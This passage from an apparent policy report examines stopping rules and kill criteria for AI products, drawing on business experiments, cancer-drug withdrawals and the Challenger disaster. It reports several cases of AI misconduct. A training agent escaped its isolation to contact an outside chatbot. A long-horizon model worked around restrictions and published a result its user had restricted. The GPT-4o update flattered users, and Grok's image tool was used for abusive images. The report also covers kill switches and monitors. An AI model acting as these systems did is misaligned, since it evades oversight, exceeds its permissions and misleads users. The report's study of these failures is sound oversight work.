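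The staff stage resembles a canary release, with the advantage that if the model deletes a file or leaks a document, much of the loss falls on the company that chose to take the risk. But employees don't represent the public well, since few of them will try to trick the model into helping with a weapon. OpenAI therefore runs more tests before public release, including tests by outside organisations for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts that monitors raised during staff use. Like Anthropic, it reserves some abilities for vetted users, through a cybersecurity program called Daybreak and a life-sciences program called Rosalind.

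OpenAI would eventually like to base these decisions on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that the company have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they are not yet required.

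A safety case can include evidence that no single number captures, such as an expert's doubts about a test. It is also easier to skew than a number, because its writers may badly want the training to continue and can always add another argument. OpenAI's reviews sometimes block a launch. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month.

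### The 35-second halt

OpenAI has also built an unusually fast kill switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 日本時事新聞, the system withdraws a job's permission to run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in the program. Most of the delay occurs because computers briefly store the last permission they received, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

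If Control Room itself fails, the models stop too. This is sensible for research, where a false alarm wastes some computing time. In a public product, the same design would turn every fault in the kill switch into an outage for all users, much as Cloudflare's switch did by accident. A company with millions of customers might prefer that its product keep running when the switch fails, but it would then need another way to stop the product.

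The 35 seconds may be only a small part of a response, as an incident on 20 September shows. An AI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent a question to a chatbot outside the company. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. The job stopped about two and a half hours after that. Control Room's full 35 seconds would have been less than half a percent of that time. People needed the rest to work out what had happened and what to do about it.

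OpenAI has since automated that decision for one kind of event. If its monitors detect that a frontier model in research has reached the internet, they alert the security team and stop the job automatically. This is the closest thing OpenAI has to a kill criterion, and it is a good one because it names a single event, leaves no room for argument about how serious the event was, and takes effect without anyone's approval. It covers research jobs, so stopping one doesn't affect paying customers.

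### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A medical pilot in Utah has much more specific numerical limits. On 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit. According to "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" (*Becker's Hospital Review*, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

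In the pilot, Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so the worst likely mistakes are much milder than they would be with pills. Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, but a doctor had originally prescribed those, whereas Nolla's AI makes the initial prescribing decision.

Under the 3/n rule, if physicians find no harmful prescription among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit would be 0.6 percent. That limit seems low enough for a cream that might irritate the skin but far too high for a drug that might damage the liver. A state that wanted to extend the program to riskier drugs would need longer stages than these.

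Each stage also protects patients differently. Approval in advance can prevent a bad prescription, while later review finds it when the patient may already be using the cream. A weekly sample may miss it. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week (an invented figure) and 1 percent were wrong, the chance of finding any error in a given week would be about 18 percent. It would probably take a month or more to notice a problem that physicians in the first stage would have caught one patient at a time.

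The reported stages loosen supervision based on the number of patients. They don't specify how many wrong prescriptions would end the pilot or return it to full approval, though Utah and Nolla Health may have privately agreed on a limit. Adding one would be easy because physicians already check the prescriptions and would only have to count the wrong ones. For example, the pilot could return to full approval after a second harmful prescription in any 500 patients.

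### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, which makes the Grok models, published one of the few numerical criteria for releasing an AI model. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, the company said that it would deploy a system only if its rate of dishonesty was below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. The test first asks a model a neutral question to find out what it believes. It then gives the model a reason to say something else, such as an instruction to defend a company's reputation, and counts a lie if the model contradicts its earlier answer.

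Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's published conditions, the criterion specifies the test, the measure and the limit, and anyone with access to the model can run a similar check. The test separates lying from ignorance, so a model that is sincerely mistaken doesn't fail. xAI also published scores showing that Grok 4 was dishonest in 43 percent of cases and Grok 4.1, from November 2025, in 46 to 49 percent, depending on whether it reasoned at length before answering.

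Those scores were within the limit, but the limit was so loose that a model could lie in almost half of the cases designed to tempt it and still pass. xAI also left no margin for error. On a 1,000-question test, a score near 50 percent can vary by about 3 points in either direction by chance, so a result of 49 percent is weak evidence that the true rate is below 50. The newer model was also less honest than the older one by this measure, and a simple pass mark, unlike a guardrail metric, gives a company no reason to respond to that decline.

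Critics can at least dispute a written limit, for instance by asking for 20 percent instead of 50. But a company that expects public criticism of its limits may choose ones its models already meet, and a limit just above the current score does little to change behaviour.

It is unclear whether the limit still governs xAI's releases in late 2026. Several companies have revised their safety policies since 2025, so the figure is best read as a record of what xAI once promised. The limit applied to deployment and did not require xAI to take a model offline if the rate exceeded 50 percent in a later test.

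### Which criteria are numerical and public

Companies may have good reasons not to disclose how many incidents would make them withdraw a feature. If criminals knew that a sixth hijacked payment would shut down a browser agent, they could stage six and then threaten to do it again. A rival could do the same with false complaints. Lawyers could also quote a public number against a company that was slow to act. A company could partly protect itself against staged attacks by publishing the criterion but not the details of how it confirms an incident. It could also still show its number to an outside auditor in confidence.

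The table compares the conditions described above. "None found" means that we found no public condition, though a company may have an internal one.

| Feature or model | Launch | Expansion | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Public, in words: a small group and new safeguards. The attack rates are public, but no pass mark is | Public, in words: success rates "much closer to zero" | None found |
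| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Public, in words: safeguards for Fable, verified users for Mythos | Public, in words: more organisations can apply for Mythos | None found |
| OpenAI's frontier models | Partly numerical: 50 deaths or $1 billion defines severe harm, but the pass marks are private | Public, in words: a safety review before staff use and before release | Public, in words: a new assessment after launch. The automatic halt applies only to research |
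| Nolla Health's prescribing AI | Public, in words: acne only, from a short list of treatments | Numerical and public: less supervision after 100 and 500 patients | None found |
| xAI's Grok models | Numerical and public in 2025: less than 50 percent dishonesty on MASK | None found | None found |

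## Do managers and regulators follow stopping rules set in advance?

AI companies have published too few withdrawal conditions for anyone to count how often they follow them. The closest evidence comes from people in other fields who had a stopping rule and then received bad news, including managers in business experiments, cancer drug regulators, and NASA officials in the months before the Challenger disaster. Many of them continued anyway, though they were more likely to stop when someone other than the project's supporters had written the rule or made the decision. Even then, some didn't stop, and others took years to do so.

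### Executives with a failing product

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports controlled experiments on senior executives. They considered whether a company should launch a new product, then reassessed it after it had done badly.

*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) uses a similar case. A fictional manufacturer, the Quality Valve Company, can spend $2.5 million on machinery to make a better emissions valve for large trucks. Two years after the launch, the valve's market share is far below the forecast because of a production problem that nobody can fix. The company should sell the equipment, because an analyst's report shows that it can expect much less from continuing than from selling at a guaranteed price.

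In the 1997 experiments, between 45 and 100 percent of the executives continued with the product, depending on the condition. All 20 academic experts who saw the same financial information chose to stop, so the case for stopping was clear. The exact size of the bias is less certain. Biyalogorsky and colleagues give the 45 to 100 percent range, but in the same article they write that 27 of 41 executives in the 1997 control group "discontinued" the product, which would mean that only 34 percent continued. One of these figures may be a mistake.

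Boulding, Morgan and Staelin then tested five ways to reduce the bias. Giving executives better information or asking them to write their own decision rule at launch helped little, and some executives ignored the rule they had written. Giving them a rule set by someone else and having a new person make the second decision helped most, but neither removed the bias completely.

This complicates Duke's advice about kill criteria and AI companies' practice of writing their own safety policies. The person who wrote a rule may find it easier to reinterpret, because they can always say it was meant for a different situation.

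### Why they kept going

The traditional explanation for why managers continue failing projects is that people defend decisions they are responsible for. If a manager launched a product, stopping it means admitting a mistake. Biyalogorsky and colleagues compared this explanation with a simpler one, that people who start out optimistic don't change their minds enough when the facts change.

The study had 142 participants, about two thirds of them MBA students and the rest mid-level managers. Some participants made the launch decision themselves, were told that success would put them on the fast track to senior management, and became the product's brand manager. For the others, a boss made the decision. These participants gave their opinions of the valve anonymously, spent two years of the scenario on a different project, and then returned to help reassess the valve.

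The researchers excluded 12 people who had opposed the launch or would presumably have done so. Of the remaining 130, 68 (52 percent) kept the failing product. The more people had liked the valve at the start, the more favourably they read the new information. They also tended to give a factor more weight if the news about it was good, even though the analyst had attributed 70 percent of the valve's financial success to market share and only 8 percent to market growth. A manager who believes in the browser agent could likewise decide, after a month of disputed payments, that the time it saves users matters most.

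The case against responsibility as a cause is weaker than the article suggests. People who had made the launch decision had more than twice the odds of continuing, and this estimate barely changed when the researchers adjusted for participants' beliefs. It lost statistical significance, but in a study of this size the effect could still be real. The evidence that early optimism distorts later judgement is much stronger.

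If optimism is the main problem, a new decision maker helps only if that person didn't already like the product. A manager from another team who was impressed by the launch presentation may be no better than the product's owner. Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend choosing someone with no earlier opinion and using stopping rules based on objective data. They also suggest making decision makers write down how they might be wrong. They warn that none of these measures is foolproof, and cite a study of commercial lending in which changing the decision maker reduced escalation but didn't eliminate it.

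Changing the decision maker isn't always an improvement. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (2017), Boulding, Guha and Staelin presented the original decision as a real option, meaning an investment that buys the right to decide again later. People who saw the project described this way took later bad news about its key events more seriously and were less likely to persist than newcomers, so the researchers recommend keeping the same decision maker in such cases. An AI company could similarly describe the launch of its browser agent as an investment in 90 days of evidence and name the events that would settle the next decision.

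Where a goal comes from also seems to affect how much people escalate their commitment. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) summarizes two experiments by Lee and colleagues in which people escalated most when they had set their own goals, less when someone had assigned the goals, and least when they had inherited them. Responsibility didn't explain the difference. The experiments concerned goals, not stopping rules, but the pattern matches the poor performance of self-written rules in 1997.

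In their own experiments with 302 participants, Nickel and colleagues also found that managers who had once abandoned a promising project too soon expected to regret doing so again, and that those most focused on potential gains were then more likely to persist with a failing one. AI companies are in a similar position if they withdraw a feature and then watch a rival succeed with something like it, because somebody will bring up that withdrawal the next time a feature reaches its kill criterion.

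### When a narrow miss encourages people to continue

A stopping rule can even make more people continue. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave an adapted version of the valve case to 128 MBA students at a university in the southeastern United States, who had an average of 8.6 years of work experience. Half learned that the valve needed a market share of at least 25 percent, and the rest saw no minimum. Everyone then read that the share was 25.25 percent after one year and 23.75 percent after two.

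Although the valve had failed to meet the minimum, 72.6 percent of those with the rule continued, compared with 50.8 percent of those without it. Among people who weren't responsible for the launch, the rule nearly doubled the share who continued, from 35.5 to 68.8 percent.

Liang's explanation is that the minimum became a goal in its own right. People work harder as they approach a goal, just as rats in a maze run faster near the food. Participants with the rule compared 23.75 percent with the 25 percent minimum and saw a product that had almost made it, while those without the rule compared it with the company's original ambitions and saw a failure. Those with the rule also rated the valve's performance as less bad and its goal as easier to reach, which fits this explanation.

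A second study, with 129 students from the same programs, tested whether participants in the first had continued only because the valve was doing so well. Liang lowered the minimum share to 10 percent and the actual share to 9.5 percent, and told participants who had the rule that the company should terminate the project if it fell short of the minimum. Even so, 60 percent of them continued.

| Percentage who continued | First study, with rule | First study, no rule | Second study, with rule | Second study, no rule |
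|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the launch | 76.7 | 66.7 | 65 | 60 |
| Not responsible | 68.8 | 35.5 | 56 | 25 |
| Everyone | 72.6 | 50.8 | 60 | 42.9 |

The second study is weaker evidence. Its overall difference was only marginally significant, although it was clearer among people who weren't responsible. Its percentages and test results also imply that Liang counted only 94 people's decisions. The exclusions described in the article should have left 121, and the article doesn't explain the gap. In both studies, most people who had launched the valve themselves continued, and the rule made no statistically significant difference to their decisions.

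The narrow miss may explain why Liang's rule backfired while the imposed rule in the 1997 experiments helped. If the valve's share had fallen to 12 percent against a minimum of 25, the minimum would have looked out of reach and people might have stopped. Liang didn't test this, because both valves missed their minimum by the same proportion, one twentieth. The participants were students rather than senior executives, though Liang cites an earlier review of many studies in which the type of participant had no effect on escalation.

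When an AI company exceeds a limit, it will probably do so by a narrow margin in most cases. A company that checks the browser agent's figures every hour will find the agent only just over its limit when it has to decide whether to shut it down, with six hijacked payments instead of five, or losses of $100,400 instead of $100,000. Liang's participants were most inclined to carry on when the miss was this narrow. Better monitoring therefore makes a breach look less serious, which strengthens the case for having software shut the agent down instead of asking someone to decide.

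Liang still recommends stopping rules, along with training for the people who apply them and a reminder of the product's ultimate goal. For the browser agent, the decision maker could first answer whether the company would launch it today given what the trial has revealed, a question with no nearby number to aim for.

### Budgets that make people stop too early

People can also stop investing too early. Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, argues that people control their spending with mental budgets. They set an amount for a type of expense, track what they spend, and resist going over. A laboratory experiment with real money showed that this can make them abandon investments that are still worth completing.

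Heath found that people set the budget at the point where total costs equal total benefits. Suppose a company has already spent $90,000 on a project that will bring in $100,000 when finished, and finishing it will cost another $20,000. The company should pay, because it would get $100,000 for $20,000 and can't recover the $90,000 either way. But the total cost would be $110,000, so someone who compares that with the $100,000 benefit will stop.

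A risk budget works in much the same way, so it might cause the same error. Past losses are often useful evidence about future ones, so if the browser agent has used its $100,000, it will probably go on costing people money. Continuing could also be unfair, since the company promised to limit what its volunteers and merchants would lose. But suppose one software fault caused $95,000 of the losses and engineers have demonstrably fixed it. The past losses would then be weak evidence about future ones, and ending the agent permanently could be the kind of mistake Heath describes. A kill criterion with clear conditions for relaunch handles this case better than an exception would, because the agent stops first and the engineers then have to prove that the fix works.

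According to Heath, people are likely to escalate only when they haven't set a budget or can't easily track their expenses. Someone who has lost money on a project will invest more time than money to rescue it, even when the two are worth the same. The company running the browser agent might therefore refuse to spend more on refunds but let engineers check orders by hand every night. If the budget counts only refunds, this unrecorded labour can make the agent appear to be within its limit.

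### How failing projects survive inside companies

Many companies don't use stopping rules. Liang cites research by Sarangee and colleagues (2014) in which no product team reported using one to reduce escalation, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project. Other companies use stage gates, and *Stage-Gate Escalation* (2020) describes how these failed to stop projects at the phone maker Sony Ericsson.

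Early in a project, there was too little information to show that its business case was wrong. Later, when information was easier to get, people were focused on finishing and had little interest in revising the case. When someone did revise it downwards, the bad news drew more attention from the organization, which seems to have made cancellation less likely. The company made these decisions before launch, when it had no users to disappoint. One company's record can't show how common this pattern is, but it suggests that a gate needs fresh evidence and people willing to look for it.

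Some companies do cancel projects during development. Klingebiel and Rammer (2021), in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, found that these firms run more projects and more varied ones. They also tend to make funding decisions in sequence, employ dedicated portfolio managers, and reward people for abandoning projects efficiently. Having other projects probably makes it easier to see what a failing one is costing. The study doesn't prove that these practices cause cancellations, since firms already good at cancelling may be more likely to adopt them. Still, rewarding a team for stopping addresses the worry that a shutdown will damage people's careers.

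### Cancer drugs that failed their follow-up trials

Cancer drugs provide a better test of rules for ending a live product. Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, but the manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients actually benefit. Each approval covers a specific use, or indication, so the FDA can withdraw a drug for bladder cancer and leave it on sale for lung cancer. An indication is therefore much like a compartment for an AI feature. The rule is weaker than a strict kill criterion, though, because the law allows the FDA to withdraw the approval if the trial fails but doesn't require it to.

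Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim (2021, *BMJ*) identified 18 such indications, for ten cancer drugs, whose confirmatory trials had failed to meet their main goal. Manufacturers had voluntarily withdrawn 11, the FDA had revoked one, and the other six were still on the drugs' labels. So two thirds had ended, a better record than most groups had in the valve experiments. But six of the 11 voluntary withdrawals happened in 2021, when the FDA was reviewing approvals of this kind across the industry. Pressure from the regulator probably influenced the timing as much as the trial results did.

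The delay between a failed trial and withdrawal varied widely. Roche's drug atezolizumab failed its confirmatory trial for previously treated bladder cancer in May 2017, and the company withdrew that use almost four years later, in March 2021. In the meantime, a second trial had replaced the first as the confirmatory test. AstraZeneca's durvalumab failed a bladder cancer trial in March 2020, and the company withdrew that use in less than a year.

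Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *JAMA*, followed 46 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, 29 had gained regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn, and 7 were still waiting for a decision. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46. The time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the study period. Those figures include the time spent running the trials, so they overstate how long anyone ignored a failure.

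In the one revocation, the manufacturer resisted, and the FDA took 16 months to act on its expert committee's vote. The FDA had approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in February 2008. Later trials found that the drug delayed the disease's progress by less than the first trial had found, and they found no evidence that it helped patients live longer. In July 2010, the committee voted 12 to 1 to remove this use from the drug's label. The manufacturer, Genentech, demanded a hearing, where patients who believed the drug was keeping them alive pleaded for it to stay. The FDA revoked the approval in November 2011.

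Independent experts don't always vote to stop, either. In April 2021, the FDA asked its cancer advisers about six indications that had failed their confirmatory trials, and they voted to keep four, partly because of results from related drugs and other trials that were still running. The manufacturer later withdrew two of those four. Like the Airbnb teams that approved most flagged launches, the advisers could weigh the failure against everything else they knew, and they usually voted to continue.

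In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. An AI company could apply the first change by starting its user survey before the browser agent launches, so that gathering the evidence for a shutdown doesn't depend on how motivated the team is after launch.

### The space shuttle's launch constraint

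According to the 1986 report of the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger disaster, NASA had a rule that could have kept the shuttle on the ground, but officials waived it flight after flight.

Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Each joint had a primary ring and a backup. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had burned through the primary ring in one joint and damaged the backup. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint on later flights, a designation for safety problems serious enough to justify not launching.

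Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The seal that failed was in a different type of joint from the one that had prompted the constraint, but it had the same basic design.

Marshall's rule allowed the waivers because a serious problem blocked launches only until engineers resolved it or there was a good enough reason to believe that it wouldn't occur on the next flight. The second condition let launches continue with the problem unresolved, and the official who had imposed the constraint could decide whether the reason was good enough. The senior managers who approved Challenger's flight didn't know about the constraint or the six waivers. The commission concluded that the waivers appeared to have been "at the expense of flight safety", and found no system that required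 all levels of management to consider them.

Each safe return also made the next waiver easier to justify. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. But the safe flights proved little. By the calculation used earlier for the browser agent's test orders, six flights without a disaster are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 39 percent per flight. Even all 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last were consistent with a rate of up to 12 percent.

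The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather because cold could stiffen the rings. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, testified that the company had tried to prove that the boosters wouldn't work and had been unable to. Normally, the contractor had to show that a launch was safe. A launch constraint is supposed to require that proof from whoever wants to fly, but by January 1986 the people who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe.

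### Which findings apply to AI features

The shuttle record concerns a criterion for blocking launches, but it also applies to AI features already in use because companies update and expand them so often. Each new version of the browser agent requires a new decision, as each shuttle flight did. If an unfixed security hole should block an update but a manager waives the rule because the hole hasn't caused any losses, the manager can make the same argument next month, with another month of apparent success to support it. GitLab's practice of giving each exception a reason and a review date helps. A company could also send each repeated waiver to a more senior person, so that the official who granted the first five couldn't grant a sixth alone.

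A safe record is much better evidence about common AI mistakes, such as buying the wrong train ticket, than it was about the space shuttle, because a browser agent may place a million orders and the shuttle flew few missions. Managers can reasonably relax a limit on such mistakes after a long safe record, but that record doesn't justify waiving a rule about a rare disaster.

Withdrawing an AI feature should be faster than withdrawing a drug. A cancer trial can take years, while the browser agent's survey produces evidence in days, and the company can turn the agent off without a hearing. Partial withdrawal should be easier too. The company could stop the agent from buying things but still let it fill in forms, much as a drug can lose approval for one use and keep it for others. But cancer drug manufacturers faced a regulator that could remove their product if they refused to withdraw it,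 and most AI features have no equivalent. Without that pressure, a company may take months to decide to turn off a feature, even if doing so takes seconds.

The experiments support giving the decision to someone with no attachment to the feature, but Liang's results suggest that this isn't enough on its own, because the rule misled people with no responsibility for the valve the most. For the browser agent, it is probably best to have one outsider set the limits before launch, software enforce them, and another outsider decide whether the agent can return. None of the experiments tested that combination.

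The experiments also leave out much of what makes withdrawal hard. Participants had no customers to disappoint, and no real salary or colleagues to protect. The product they were deciding about was also a poor investment, so stopping it would have helped their company. A browser agent can be profitable when it reaches its limit, especially if merchants absorb most of the losses. Obeying the rule would then cost the company revenue to protect other people, a choice that participants in the valve experiments did not face.

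## What happened when AI products went wrong after launch?

Several AI products have gone wrong in public since 2025, and none of the companies is known to have announced beforehand what result would make it withdraw its product. Most acted after people complained, and took from a day to a few weeks. OpenAI also stopped two models before the public could use them, which seems to have been much easier.

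### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

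The fault came from the way OpenAI trained the update. During training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

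Before launch, OpenAI checked the update in four ways. Automated tests of its skills and behaviour generally looked good. Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one, and they seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some of them thought it felt slightly off.

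None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but the company hadn't made that research part of its launch review. It did test for hallucination and deception, but it used those tests mainly to track progress rather than to decide whether a model could launch.

OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and the doubts of a few experts. It launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

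The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' approval and then judged it partly by users' approval, so it was likely to do well whether or not its answers were good for people. The Bing bug that raised advertising revenue by making the search results worse misled people in a similar way. Releasing the update more slowly might not have helped much if OpenAI had relied on the same measures at every stage. A guardrail metric for flattery, such as how often the model praised a plainly bad plan, would have been more useful.

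A rule about testers' concerns might also have stopped the launch. The rule suggested earlier for the browser agent would have paused the update for a week if two testers were worried. However, OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If they had doubts every time, overruling them may have seemed reasonable at the time. Still, delaying a personality change by a week would have done the company and its users very little harm.

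### Five days from release to rollback

OpenAI monitored the GPT-4o update for two days after completing the release. By Sunday 27 April, the model clearly wasn't behaving as the company expected. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, to quickly reduce the model's flattery. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

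The episode lasted about five days. That is very fast compared with the withdrawal of a cancer drug, but slow compared with Booking.com's circuit breaker, which stopped a faulty feature within a second. The two-step response was sensible because the new instructions reduced the harm while engineers prepared a slower but more complete fix. A company could do the same with the browser agent by lowering its purchase limit immediately, then shutting it down once orders in progress were safe.

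Public complaints probably played a large part in OpenAI's decision. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) links the rollback to widespread reports that ChatGPT was flattering people and even supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI also mentions its own monitoring of early use. Both gave the company reason to roll back, so it's impossible to tell whether it would have acted as quickly without the complaints. OpenAI had not published a level of sycophancy that would require a rollback, and it would have had trouble setting one because its launch review didn't include a test for sycophancy.

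OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers' doubts. The company disclosed those in a second account three days later. Willison (2025), who had called the first account "relatively thin", was delighted with the second and compared it to a good postmortem of an outage. The difference matters to anyone studying whether companies heed warnings, because readers of the first account would have concluded that OpenAI's checks had missed the problem, when some of its experts had noticed something and the company had launched anyway.

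In the second account, OpenAI also said it would change its launch reviews. It would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before general release.

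This promise covers launches, but OpenAI did not say what level of bad behaviour would make it withdraw a model already in use.

### Removing a model that people were attached to

The April rollback was relatively easy because the previous version was still available and people had used the new one for only a few days. OpenAI had much more trouble when it tried to remove GPT-4o itself. On 7 August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and took GPT-4o off ChatGPT's menu without warning. By then, GPT-4o had been part of ChatGPT for 15 months.

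Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could keep using the model, and the company restored it within a week. Altman also promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

OpenAI tried again to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2026. On 29 January, it announced that it would retire the model on 13 February and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead, about six months after its first attempt.

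OpenAI was replacing an old model with a new one, so this case doesn't show how users would respond to a withdrawal for safety reasons. They might accept it more readily if the company could show them evidence of harm. But evidence didn't persuade the patients who asked the FDA to keep Avastin on sale for breast cancer, and it may not persuade users who feel that a chatbot is helping them.

Users' attachment to a model can also be part of the harm. After the April rollback, OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the dangers of a sycophantic model, and said that far more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. The users who protest most about losing a model may therefore include some of those the company should worry about most. Their protests are a poor guide to whether the model is safe, but a company should still take them seriously, because suddenly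 removing a model can distress people who rely on it.

The second attempt had two advantages over the first. OpenAI gave users two weeks' notice, and most people had already moved to newer models. A company with a harmful feature can't wait until almost nobody uses it, but it can prepare users from the start for a possible withdrawal. This is another reason for the browser agent's expiry date.

### Features that lasted days, and one that stayed

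Other companies have removed AI features even faster. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, reports that a Google Earth AI feature lasted a day in July 2026 and that Meta's AI photo tool on Instagram lasted a week, though according to a Campaign India headline the tool lasted only four days. The removals came just before European rules on labelling AI content took effect, and Stan attributes them to a backlash against low-quality AI content. Neither company is known to have published a kill criterion.

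Both withdrawals suggest that a large company can pull a feature within days when it wants to. They are much weaker evidence that it would follow a rule requiring it to, because public criticism gave the companies a reason to act whether or not they had such a rule. Few users could have become attached to either feature in that time. The quick withdrawals may also mean that the companies tested the features on too few people, or that their tests measured the wrong things, as OpenAI's had in April 2025.

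xAI's response to harm from its Grok chatbot was slower and less complete. In late December 2025, a new feature on X, the social network that belongs to the same company, made it easy for people to edit photos with Grok by typing a request. Many used it to make sexualised images of women, and in some cases children, without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

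On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. X argued that this would make abusers easier to hold accountable, while the British government objected that it turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Several governments had already condemned the feature, and Indonesia and Malaysia soon blocked Grok. On 14 January, X announced it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on its network to edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Journalists continued to find ways around the restrictions.

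X never withdrew image editing altogether, and it took more than two weeks to ban the most harmful use. At the rate estimated by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, each day of delay would have meant about 270,000 more sexualised images, though the limit on free users may have reduced the daily number after 9 January.

xAI's published limits didn't help here, because they concerned dishonesty, deaths and financial damage, and millions of abusive images could appear without crossing any of them. A criterion for this one feature could have been very simple. It could have required xAI to turn off editing of real people's photos as soon as staff confirmed a single sexualised image of a child.

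Most of the victims were also not the people using the feature. A guardrail metric based on users' ratings would have missed the harm, because those who asked for the images got what they wanted. A company also has to count complaints from outsiders, as with the merchants who bear some of the browser agent's losses, and give people who have never used the feature an easy way to report harm.

### A model that OpenAI paused among its own staff

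In 2026, OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains that the model then behaved in ways that the company's tests had not caught. When it met a technical restriction, it often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

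OpenAI's existing safeguards mostly judged one action at a time. This worked badly for a model that could take a long series of steps, each of which looked acceptable, towards a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused staff access and made several changes:

- It turned the failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.
- It built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work.
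- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards by the time it published its account several weeks later.

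The evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure it had built them to stop, so the results are weaker evidence of how they would handle new kinds. The recreated situations were also imperfect copies, and the model didn't always attempt the same actions again. When the monitor pauses a task, the user can decide that it was a false alarm and continue, which leaves the decision with the person who most wants the task finished.

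Even a limited trial can have effects a company can't reverse. In one case, the model published a research result outside OpenAI, although its user had told it to share the result only inside the company. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but outsiders had already seen the idea and used it in their own work. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but leaking a password or medical record would have been much more serious.

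OpenAI did not publish a threshold for the pause or say how long it lasted. Unlike the companies in most of the other cases, OpenAI appears to have acted on its monitoring rather than on public anger. It also had little to lose from stopping, because the only users were its own staff, who could go back to older models.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

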